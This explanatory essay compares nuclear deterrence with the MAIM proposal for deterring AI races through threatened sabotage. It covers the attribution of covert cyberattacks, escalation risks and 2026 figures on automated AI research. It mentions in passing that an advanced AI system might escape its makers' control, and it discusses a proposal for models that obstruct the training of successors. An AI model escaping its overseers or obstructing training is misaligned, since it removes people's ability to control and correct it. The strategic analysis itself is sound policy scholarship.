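# AI, Nuclear-Style Deterrence and the Problem of Attributing Covert Cyber Operations

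## What nuclear deterrence needs and what makes an operation covert

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack by convincing it that an attack would do it more harm than good. Between nuclear powers, it has produced a lasting stalemate in which each rival holds back because attacking first would leave it worse off. Some strategists now expect advanced AI to produce a similar stalemate, in which states would restrain their most ambitious AI projects for fear that rivals would sabotage them. Much of that sabotage would be secret cyberattacks, but deterrence theory developed around nuclear weapons, which nobody can use in secret.

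Suppose a company's training run, the long computation on many thousands of chips that turns data into an AI model, fails or produces a worse model than the engineers predicted. The cause could be a software bug, a batch of faulty chips, or an intruder who altered a few lines of code. If there was an intruder, several governments may have had the motive and the skill, and each knows that the others will be suspected too. The company's own government may want to retaliate, but it does not yet know whether anyone attacked. After a nuclear explosion over one of its cities, it would know that someone had attacked, and it would probably have little doubt about who was responsible.

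### Punishment, denial and credibility

The political scientist Glenn Snyder, in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), helped to distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment prevents an act by threatening harm that outweighs its gains, as when a government promises to answer sabotage with sanctions or missiles. Deterrence by denial prevents an act by making it likely to fail. A company practises it by cutting its data centre off from the internet and checking every change to its code.

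A rough inequality shows how the two differ. An attack tempts a calculating rival when

p × G > r × C

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is what success would bring, r is the chance that retaliation follows, and C is what the retaliation would cost. Denial lowers p. Punishment works through r and C together, and a very large C can make up for a small r. Put the expected gain, p × G, at 8. If the penalty is 1,000, a one per cent chance of suffering it is enough to deter. If the penalty is 12, the attacker has to expect it at least two times in three.

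Nuclear retaliation is comparable to the penalty of 1,000, while most plausible responses to a cyberattack are closer to 12. Deterrence of cyberattacks is therefore far more sensitive to anything that lowers r, such as doubt about who was responsible. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) starts from the observation that the attacker multiplies the penalty by the probability that the victim correctly identifies the source, which reduces the expected penalty.

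Disbelief also lowers r. A threat is credible when the rival believes that the threatening state would carry it out, and the economist Thomas Schelling spent much of his career studying threats that would be ruinous to carry out. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) discusses a memo that Schelling wrote for President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. West Berlin lay a hundred miles inside East Germany, surrounded by overwhelming Soviet-bloc conventional forces. Schelling assumed that an early American threat of all-out nuclear attack would not deter a move against the city, because Moscow would not believe it. He proposed instead that, if nuclear weapons had to be used, the United States should use a few as signals in a "war of nerve", each one raising the risk that both sides would lose control.

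Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official of the period, thought this was foolish. He argued that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, the Americans would then use twelve, and sooner or later one side would launch a full first strike to gain the advantage. Gavin thinks Nitze found the flaw in Schelling's scheme, and it is hard to see where the exchange was supposed to stop.

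Berlin shows that credibility depends on the stakes. A state can more easily convince others that it would avenge its own cities than that it would risk those cities for something smaller. A spoiled training run looks like a small thing to risk a war over, unless its owner believes that the future balance of power depended on it.

### From a secure second strike to mutual assured destruction

If two hostile states keep all their nuclear missiles in the open, whichever fires first can destroy the other's missiles and escape retaliation, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first. A state can protect itself by burying some missiles in hardened silos and putting others on submarines, so that enough would survive any attack to devastate the attacker. This ability is called a secure second strike, and it means a rival can no longer escape retaliation by firing first. When both states have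 it, neither gains by attacking, a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD).

In the speech *Mutual Deterrence*, Robert McNamara (1967), then Secretary of Defense, gave figures for the American deterrent. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers below ground, 656 more launchers on 41 submarines, most of them at sea at any time, and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each. McNamara estimated that 400 of those, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. A Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed four-fifths of the alert weapons and left about 440, still enough to do that damage. McNamara also insisted that the capability had to be credible, meaning that a potential aggressor must believe both that the force would survive and that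 the will to use it was "unwavering".

Strategists disagreed about how hard deterrence was to achieve. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written by Albert Wohlstetter at RAND in 1958, challenged the comfortable view that major war had ended because both sides had the bomb. "Deterrence, however, is not automatic," Wohlstetter wrote, and he argued that achieving it in the 1960s would be much harder than most people believed. Others held that a handful of survivable weapons would be enough, given what each could destroy. The disagreement has never fully gone away, and it matters for AI because a modest improvement in finding submarines could upset a delicate balance, whereas only a near-perfect ability to find them could do so if a handful of surviving weapons is enough.

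### Why the superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable

For a second strike to work, weapons must survive the first strike and then reach their targets. If a Soviet defence stopped half of the 440 in the earlier example, 220 would get through, well short of McNamara's 400. A missile defence can therefore undo a rival's second strike without destroying any missiles on the ground. It can also add to the temptation to strike first, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might stop the weapons left after a first strike.

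In a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, McNamara (1966) argued that if the United States built a defence of its cities against a heavy Soviet attack, the Soviet Union would add missiles until enough could again get through, because it needed a deterrent as much as the United States did. Both sides would have spent money without reducing either the risk of an attack or the damage it would cause. In June 1967 McNamara made the case in person to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as "bemused". In a speech that September, partly preserved in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he called this process the "action-reaction phenomenon". He still announced a deployment in the same speech, though not of the heavy system he had argued against.

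Five years later the two governments wrote the argument into law. Under the 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, or ABM Treaty, neither could build a defence of its whole territory. Each could have one site around its capital and another around a field of intercontinental missiles, at least 1,300 kilometres apart, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each. (A later protocol cut this to a single site.) According to the official summary of the treaty, each country thereby leaves "unchallenged the penetration capability" of the other's retaliatory missiles. Interceptors around cities weaken the other side's deterrent by protecting the people it threatens. The treaty could allow interceptors around missile fields because they help a second strike to survive. McNamara's memorandum had estimated that a limited system might save 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles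 in a heavy attack.

In its letter submitting the treaty to President Nixon, the U.S. Department of State (1972) wrote that limits on defences would also curb the race in offensive missiles, because neither side would need more of them to overcome the other's defences.

The bargain depended on each side being able to watch the other. Article XII provided for verification by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and each party promised not to interfere with them or deliberately hide things from them. Launchers and large radars are hard to hide and easy to count, but a state has no comparable way to count a rival's stock of malicious code.

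The treaty does not prove that both governments believed in MAD. Gavin reports from declassified records that Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and never accepted the core of the stability argument. After signing, the United States spent enormous sums on accurate missiles suited to destroying Soviet forces, as a state would if it still hoped to escape mutual vulnerability. It had also promised to use nuclear weapons to protect its allies, which is hard to reconcile with a doctrine under which using them would be ruinous for any state. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

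### Strategic stability and its paradox

Strategic stability is a condition in which no side has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for a decisive advantage. Gavin, following the physicist and nuclear policy analyst James Acton, notes that its advocates have never agreed on a definition. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin (2026) define it more narrowly, as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. The wider definition is more useful for AI because the race itself is a large part of the worry.

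Safety from nuclear war can make smaller attacks more tempting. This is the stability-instability paradox, which goes back to another work by Snyder, from 1965. If both sides know that nuclear war would be suicide, each can expect the other not to start one over a border clash, a proxy war or a damaged power station, so a lesser attack looks safer. Schelling later asked whether strategic stability is "always, usually, or seldom, a good thing", and Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) treats the paradox as the classic reason to hesitate over the answer.

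Trinkunas and Lin tentatively suggest that the war in Ukraine fits the pattern. Russia invaded, Western states sent Ukraine advanced weapons, and each side did the other serious harm while fearing to go nuclear. The war also shows the limits of the paradox. In 2022 the Biden administration took the risk of Russian nuclear use seriously enough to limit what it supplied, so the fear of nuclear war still constrained the conflict at lower levels. A small attack is less tempting when the attacker thinks it is more likely to lead to a large war.

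Sabotage of a computer system is near the bottom of this scale. It may kill nobody, and it is far too minor for a nuclear threat to deter it credibly. Unlike with an invasion, there is also a fair chance that the victim will never learn who did it.

### Clandestine and covert operations

A clandestine operation is one whose existence is hidden, whereas a covert operation is one whose sponsor is hidden, even if its effects are in plain view. People often use the two words interchangeably. An intruder who slightly corrupts a training run, so that the engineers blame their own design, has carried out a clandestine operation. Wiping the company's servers would be obvious sabotage, but the operation would still be covert if investigators could not trace it to a government.

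An operation can move from the first condition to the second. Baliga and colleagues recount that while Stuxnet, a piece of malicious code, was wrecking centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. Stuxnet became known only when security researchers in Europe found the code.

The difference matters considerably for deterrence by punishment. The victim of a clandestine operation does not know that there is anything to punish, whereas the victim of a covert operation knows this but does not know whom to punish.

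### The three questions of attribution

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, divides it into three questions: which machine the attack came from, which person launched it, and which party is ultimately to blame. In a conflict between states, the third question is usually which government is to blame. Investigators first have to tell an attack from an accident, which may be the hardest part for the owner of a failed training run.

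Lin's worked example shows how much the answers can differ. Somebody breaks into a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, aged 84, who knows nothing about it. The intruder, George, is operating her machine from Greece. He is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group is a close friend of a senior officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Over dinner two weeks earlier, the officer complained to him of trouble with some activity at a facility in San Francisco, but they did not discuss computers.

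Investigators can use technical evidence to get from San Francisco to Karen's computer, and on to Greece if the right records exist and the law lets them look. Technical evidence from the Greek machine will not by itself show that George was typing, since someone could have stolen his password. To show that, they need other material, such as an informant or an intercepted message. Lin thinks that even then one could make a plausible case for holding any one of Greece, China, the crime group or Russia responsible. No agreed international rule determines which one it is, so the choice is a political judgement about the facts.

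If a warship of the imaginary state of Elbonia fires a missile at an American ship, the markings on its hull show which government it belongs to. Elbonia may protest that the captain acted alone, but by international convention a state answers for its armed forces, so Elbonia has to prove the claim, for example by putting the captain on trial or opening its message logs. Lin traces the convention to the fact that historically only states have had the means to build and use weapons that could threaten another nation's security. Very few states could launch a nuclear missile, and sensors can also track a missile back to its launch point. A missile from a submerged submarine would be harder to attribute, but the only suspects would be the few states that have such submarines.

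Malicious code has none of these properties. It carries no national markings, it travels through computers whose owners are innocent, and criminals and teenagers can write it, not just armies. William Lynn, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said in 2010 that a missile comes with a "return address" and a computer virus generally does not.

Still, an attacker cannot be certain of staying anonymous either. An intruder cannot know what sensors the victim has placed, which forum an intelligence service has infiltrated, or who will talk. According to Lin, deterrence in cyberspace is possible only because of this uncertainty. In the inequality above, hiding lowers r, but even an attacker who has hidden well cannot be sure that r is zero.

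### Two meanings of an "AI stalemate"

"AI stalemate" can mean a stalemate over AI, in which rivals deter each other from building a dominant system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes one called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. MAIM is meant to deter a research project, and the harm it threatens is mostly to computers.

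The phrase can also refer to the existing nuclear stalemate after AI has changed the weapons and sensors it depends on. Hendrycks and colleagues list some possibilities: a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, AI that locates mobile missile launchers, and missile defence that works. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) raises a similar concern about a wide gap in AI between nuclear rivals. In this sense, deterrence is still meant to prevent a nuclear attack, as it has been since the 1950s, and the danger is that one side loses its secure second strike.

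MAD might survive even if states never deter each other from building powerful AI, because submarines might stay hard to find. But fear about the nuclear balance also gives states a motive for sabotage. A government that expects a rival's next model to expose its own submarines has a reason to make the training run fail.

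## The argument that threats of sabotage could produce an AI stalemate

A government that fears a rival's AI project can try to overtake it, steal from it or sabotage it. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of sabotage would discourage great powers from racing for dominance. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published the proposal in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

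### Why a rival's superintelligence would look like a threat to survival

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of it could set superhuman scientists and engineers to work on weapons. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the proposal, gives missile defences, drones and cyberweapons as examples. It puts more weight on speed, because the leading state could field new weapons faster than its rivals could learn to counter the old ones. That state might eventually escape nuclear deterrence altogether.

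Failure would also be dangerous, because a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control could harm other countries as easily as the one that built it. Rivals would therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or failed, and the leading state could not talk them out of that fear. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that Russia would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

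This argument assumes a large lead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a short lead could matter in what they call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has speculated about doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old pace.

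A large lead in AI might still not give a country dominance. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model it could not build, because a trained model is a set of files and the companies guard them poorly. A defender of MAIM, commenting under their article, suggested counting theft as sabotage, since it narrows the gap. Wildeford and Delaney also expect that a nuclear power could protect its missiles from AI-enabled attack well enough to keep a credible second strike, which is harder to reconcile with MAIM. If a few surviving missiles are enough to deter, as some Cold War strategists believed, losing the AI race would seriously endanger a nuclear power but not necessarily end its independence.

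### What saboteurs could do, and how the proposal would restrain them

Large AI projects are conspicuous and fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They consider security at most AI companies remarkably lax, and the supply chains for the best chips so delicate that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it would rather spend on competing with its rivals.

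Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from mild to severe. The ladder starts with espionage and moves up through covert operations that degrade training runs, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unconnected with AI. A state that climbs slowly gives its rival several chances to stop. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds a less reassuring reason for starting low. Abecassis argues that nobody knows how well the milder attacks would work, so a state has to try them to find out whether it needs the harsher ones.

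The proposal also includes measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell each other what they regard as intolerable and how they would respond. They would hold talks to refine those limits as the technology changed, and eventually allow inspections. They would build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots. They would avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals saw it as a bid for dominance.

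This last measure would require each state to leave exposed the very project it values, whereas the ABM Treaty left the superpowers' cities exposed but still let them protect their missiles. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that someone who wants MAIM to work therefore has a reason to oppose the highest grade of security at AI companies. But weak security lets in criminals and smaller states as well as the rival great power, and the same 2025 strategy also aims to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands.

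### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects and will hold back for fear of sabotage. They also recommend that states preserve this situation and make it more stable. Their paper describes states as "already approaching" a dynamic like mutual assured destruction. In their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they more cautiously expect that MAIM "will become the default regime".

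The forecast and the recommendation need different support. The forecast would gain support if governments made such threats or carried them out, and developers slowed down in response. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why nobody could yet observe threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress, apart from export controls on chips. Clandestine sabotage would leave no public trace, so its apparent absence proves little, but a threat cannot deter anyone who has not heard it. Supporting the recommendation requires a comparison with the other ways states might handle the race. It could be sound even if no such standoff exists yet, provided governments could build one and it would be safer than the alternatives.

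### Two checklists for deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make mutual assured destruction work and looked for each of them in MAIM.

| What makes nuclear deterrence work | The position with AI, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | Missing. A state can approach superintelligence in small steps |
| The victim sees the attack coming | Missing. Developers may hide or disperse their computers, and outsiders may misjudge even a visible project |
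| The victim knows who attacked | Missing. AI could imitate another country's code and methods |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Unclear. Nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable |
| Retaliation succeeds | Unclear. Owners can rebuild data centres or move the training elsewhere |
| The weapons stay under control | Unclear. An advanced AI system might escape its makers |
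| Both sides understand all this | Missing. Governments do not yet act on MAIM's logic |

Hendrycks and Khoja think the comparison with nuclear deterrence is flawed, and describe it as a teaching aid. They argue that MAIM does not require a force that can survive an attack and retaliate, because it involves disrupting a project before it succeeds. They liken this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that MAIM does not require attribution, because a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

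The Iranian parallel fits the proposed attacks better than a nuclear exchange does, but it is a poor guide to their consequences. This is because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

Abecassis took his seven conditions from the general theory of deterrence, so his test does not depend on the nuclear comparison. The rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line. The deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. It must also be able and willing to carry out its threat, and the rival must believe this. The threatened loss must exceed the rival's net gain, and the rival must respond to costs and benefits. Abecassis thinks MAIM's main problem is the lack of clear red lines that a state can monitor, and he doubts that sabotage could hurt enough to deter. He is more open about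 the last condition. Governments often avoid risk, and one might turn down a gamble with a favorable expected return if it has a high chance of losing an enormous investment.

### The proposed red line in late 2026

Hendrycks has suggested that the red line for triggering sabotage be a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects this cycle of AI improving AI to take months and to be visible enough for a rival to disrupt it.

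Abecassis objects that this would have a state respond very late, when it had the least room for error. The rival could also approach the line by "salami slicing", taking steps so small that none of them justifies an attack. A company could not easily avoid the line by staying out of research automation, because AI abilities tend to advance together, and a model that is much better at programming will probably be better at AI research too.

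Two companies have since published measurements of how close they are. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. A Chinese-language report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the results. In August 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, led about 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. More than 90 per cent of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of the work measured was fully autonomous. These are the company's own figures, and Claude had a large part in producing them. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records,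 Claude studied how staff and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar position. OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human labour. But people still set the priorities, and over the previous six months more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

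OpenAI's November figures show rapid but uneven progress. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

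By these figures, neither company has crossed Hendrycks's line, because people still direct their large fleets of agents. The figures also support the worry about salami slicing, since Anthropic's share went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months without any single event that a foreign government could have treated as a provocation. A rival that waited for 100 per cent would let the project reach its most dangerous point, but if it attacked at 50 per cent, it would be attacking what the other country regards as ordinary commercial software development.

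Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. Laws against "unreasonable" conduct also constrain people without defining the term. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks fail to settle what is intolerable, a state can show what it will not accept through an early and mild act of sabotage.

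Vagueness works in these cases, but both sides already agree roughly on what a catastrophic attack on a power grid would look like. They have no such agreement about research automation, which companies advertise to investors. Mild sabotage would also be a confusing message if the engineers mistook it for a bug.

### What a rival can see

A state cannot enforce even a clear red line if it cannot tell when its rival has crossed it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake it for a superintelligence project and set off an unnecessary attack. Arnold also worries that they could miss a new design for AI models until it was too late to respond.

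Arnold, a political scientist, gives four reasons why these errors are likely:

- Chips and data centres are only rough guides to progress, because better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 with R1, a strong model that had cost far less than its American counterparts.
- A breakthrough may come too fast for spies to notice it and for leaders to act.
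- Many laboratories at many sites are working on advanced AI, and an intelligence service would have to watch them all.
- Spying is itself provocative. An agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to get there, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to respond. The measurements from 2026 cannot settle this, because they show a fairly steady approach to automated research over several months but not how fast progress would be after full automation.

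Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They propose verifying where chips are and inspecting data centres with the help of AI. They expect governments to accept such measures only under pressure, which the threat of sabotage would supply. Abecassis had already objected that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it must make the threat to get the inspections. Ordinary espionage could solve this problem if it were good enough, but Arnold disputes that it is.

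Even a spy inside an AI lab could find the evidence there hard to interpret. Anthropic itself says that at present "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". METR, an evaluation group, had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Even the people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained considerably uncertain. A foreign intelligence service would have worse access and would have to decide whether to attack based on what it found.

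### How often sabotage would have to succeed

Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and an outcome in which it shows restraint at 40. Racing costs 10, whatever happens. Its rival's sabotage succeeds with probability s and leaves the government with an outcome worth L, before counting the cost of racing. On average, racing is then worth

(1 − s) × 100 + s × L − 10

and sabotage deters when this comes to less than 40, which is the case when

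s > 50 / (100 − L).

If a sabotaged racer ends with nothing, L is 0, and sabotage deters once it succeeds more than 50 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the success rate needed for deterrence depends on L.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that L is much higher. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they wrote that halting would impose "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", since the state loses its programme either way. A state that halts is then better off only by the money it saves. That puts L at 40, and sabotage must now succeed about 83 per cent of the time to deter. If sabotage only delays the project and leaves the racer with 60, the formula gives 125 per cent, which means that even certain sabotage would not deter.

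Abecassis expects sabotage to slow AI projects down. Engineers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference before training ended and could go back to the last good saved copy. An attack on the chips would have to spread through different kinds of hardware run by different operators, who could turn off the power. He says even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the two sides sabotage each other's projects and carry on more slowly.

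OpenAI published some accidental evidence on the same point. In August 2026 it restricted work on Astra, its most capable class of models, to more secure computing environments. The computing power assigned to Astra in one kind of training fell by a further 59.2 per cent the following week, but an increase for other models offset about 85 per cent of that fall. OpenAI imposed these limits itself and its chips were unharmed, so sabotage could well do more damage. But if a saboteur spoils one training run and leaves the machines working, the laboratory can put them to other uses within days.

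A state could instead make L negative by threatening things that the rival values more than its AI project. If L were −100, sabotage would deter the rival even if it succeeded only 25 per cent of the time. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to shift from denial towards punishment in this way, which he considers far more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM could be useful even against a government determined to race. Such a government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. It might also choose less risky research methods if those attracted less sabotage. If it pressed on regardless, other states would know its intentions. These are real benefits, but there would be no stalemate if the government kept racing at a slower pace. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a robust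 response.

### Whether the threat would itself start a war

Threats can deter sabotage, as they can other attacks. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Faced with that threat, China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as a success for vague red lines. If it does deter rivals from attacking the American power grid, it could also deter them from attacking American data centres, and China would lose the means by which MAIM is supposed to restrain the United States.

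The higher rungs of the ladder are worse. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the RAND team's view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that American commanders apparently could not tell whether an approaching Chinese long-range missile carried a conventional warhead. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a gradual climb would give leaders time to reconsider, much as Schelling hoped that a few nuclear weapons used as signals in a crisis over Berlin would. Nitze objected to Schelling that each side might answer a signal with a larger one, and that objection applies here too.

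States would also face pressure to strike early, because a rival that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it. Waiting for certainty would therefore be risky. Arnold describes how the fear could escalate, as each side suspects that the other is about to attack and decides to go first. Rehman and colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MAIM's threat is credible only if states would have a strong reason to strike first once a rival crossed the line, which is the opposite of strategic stability. The standoff can therefore be stable only while everyone is confident that nobody has crossed the line.

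Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but attribute them to the race itself. They argue that great powers would consider attacking a superintelligence project whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders, talks and inspections would at least make states less likely to attack out of panic. The strength of this defence depends on the forecast discussed earlier. Rules for sabotage threats are an improvement if states are bound to make such threats anyway, but otherwise a government that adopts MAIM as policy introduces a danger it could have avoided.

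### What a 25 per cent estimate measures

Delaney has tried to put a number on the forecast, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the Americans alone had superintelligence. Given that expectation, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that Chinese attacks would set American AI back by half a year or longer. Given both, he puts the chance of Washington giving way instead of courting a world war at 60 per cent. Together,

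0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

His 25 per cent figure is strictly the chance that Chinese attacks delay AI development by at least six months and the United States then retreats. He presents it as the chance that these pressures cause such a delay. But his definition of Chinese attacks already includes the delay, so the chance of attacks that cause it is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. Neither figure includes cases where the threat works without China having to carry it out, which is how nuclear deterrence has worked.

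The three inputs are one analyst's judgement, and small changes in them matter. Raising all three by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering them by ten gives 15 per cent. The 70 per cent may be too high, because Mazarr reports that, according to most accounts, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They think of the competition as gradual and care about using AI across the economy as well as having the best model. However, Delaney's figure allows for growth in China's understanding of AI, and the speed of recent progress may increase that understanding.

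### Restraint and resilience instead of sabotage

The critics instead propose removing the reasons for an attack. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States show restraint in using new capabilities, so that nobody thinks those capabilities are meant for subjugating others. In the race example, this raises the value of restraint. If a government thinks its rival will exploit its restraint, it may value holding back at only 10 instead of 40, and sabotage that wipes out the project would have to succeed 80 per cent of the time to deter it. If it trusts its rival enough to value restraint at 60, a 30 per cent success rate is enough.

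Trust of that kind is hard to create. Delaney, citing work by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, considers whether the United States could commit in advance not to use its new power to overthrow China's government. But if the United States were powerful enough to do that, it could also break its promise. One possible solution is to build American models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and obstruct any attempt to train a successor without the same rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint. China would also need a way to verify that the models had this rule and that it would hold in a system more capable than any its inspectors had tested.

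Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on the fact that neither side could gain by striking first. The closest equivalent for AI is a project that can survive an attack, so in addition to promises, he would have the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, keep spare capacity and preserve its ability to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War and propose making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict without interrupting American progress.

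Mazarr's case depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no country ever faces a single moment of defeat. The company figures support him on the unevenness, with agents three times as successful at some research tasks as at others, but they support him less on the pace. A rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is gradual in that it has no obvious threshold, but a government that reviews its strategy once a year could miss most of it.

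Resilience would also make rivals more anxious if they shared Hendrycks's fears. A hidden and hardened AI project is harder to sabotage and inspect, so a government that expects superintelligence to bring dominance would see it as preparation for dominance. Abecassis would have governments draw their red lines earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the concentration of enough computing power in data centres to train the most advanced models. Factories and data centres of that size are far easier to monitor than the degree of AI autonomy inside a laboratory. But these red lines would prevent advanced AI altogether, along with some of its benefits, and both governments would have to give up an industry in which they are now investing heavily.

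## Whether sabotage can deter when nobody knows who did it

Critics and defenders of MAIM disagree about whether it matters that a victim might never learn who sabotaged its AI project. Wildeford and Delaney count this against the proposal and expect AI to make attribution harder, perhaps impossible if an attack comes from a swarm of AI systems with no clear operator. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because states would be disrupting threatening projects rather than retaliating for attacks.

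### The threat to disable and the threat to punish

The two sides of this debate are talking about different threats. A state can threaten to disable a rival's project if it becomes dangerous, and to punish anyone who sabotages the state's own project.

The threat to disable works by making the project likely to fail, and the developer's prospects are equally bad whether the saboteur is Chinese, Russian or unknown. Several possible saboteurs may even deter better than one. If three rivals would each attack independently with a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. A developer that could live with the risk from any one of them might give in to all three. (In practice, each of the three might leave the job to the others.)

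To punish an attack, a government has to identify the attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap in American policy. It proposes that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals a model or attacks AI infrastructure. The detailed rules would be largely classified, and the public version would be short and deliberately less specific. Even if the government leaves the penalty vague, it still has to decide which country to sanction. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend avoids this problem, because spare capacity helps against any saboteur.

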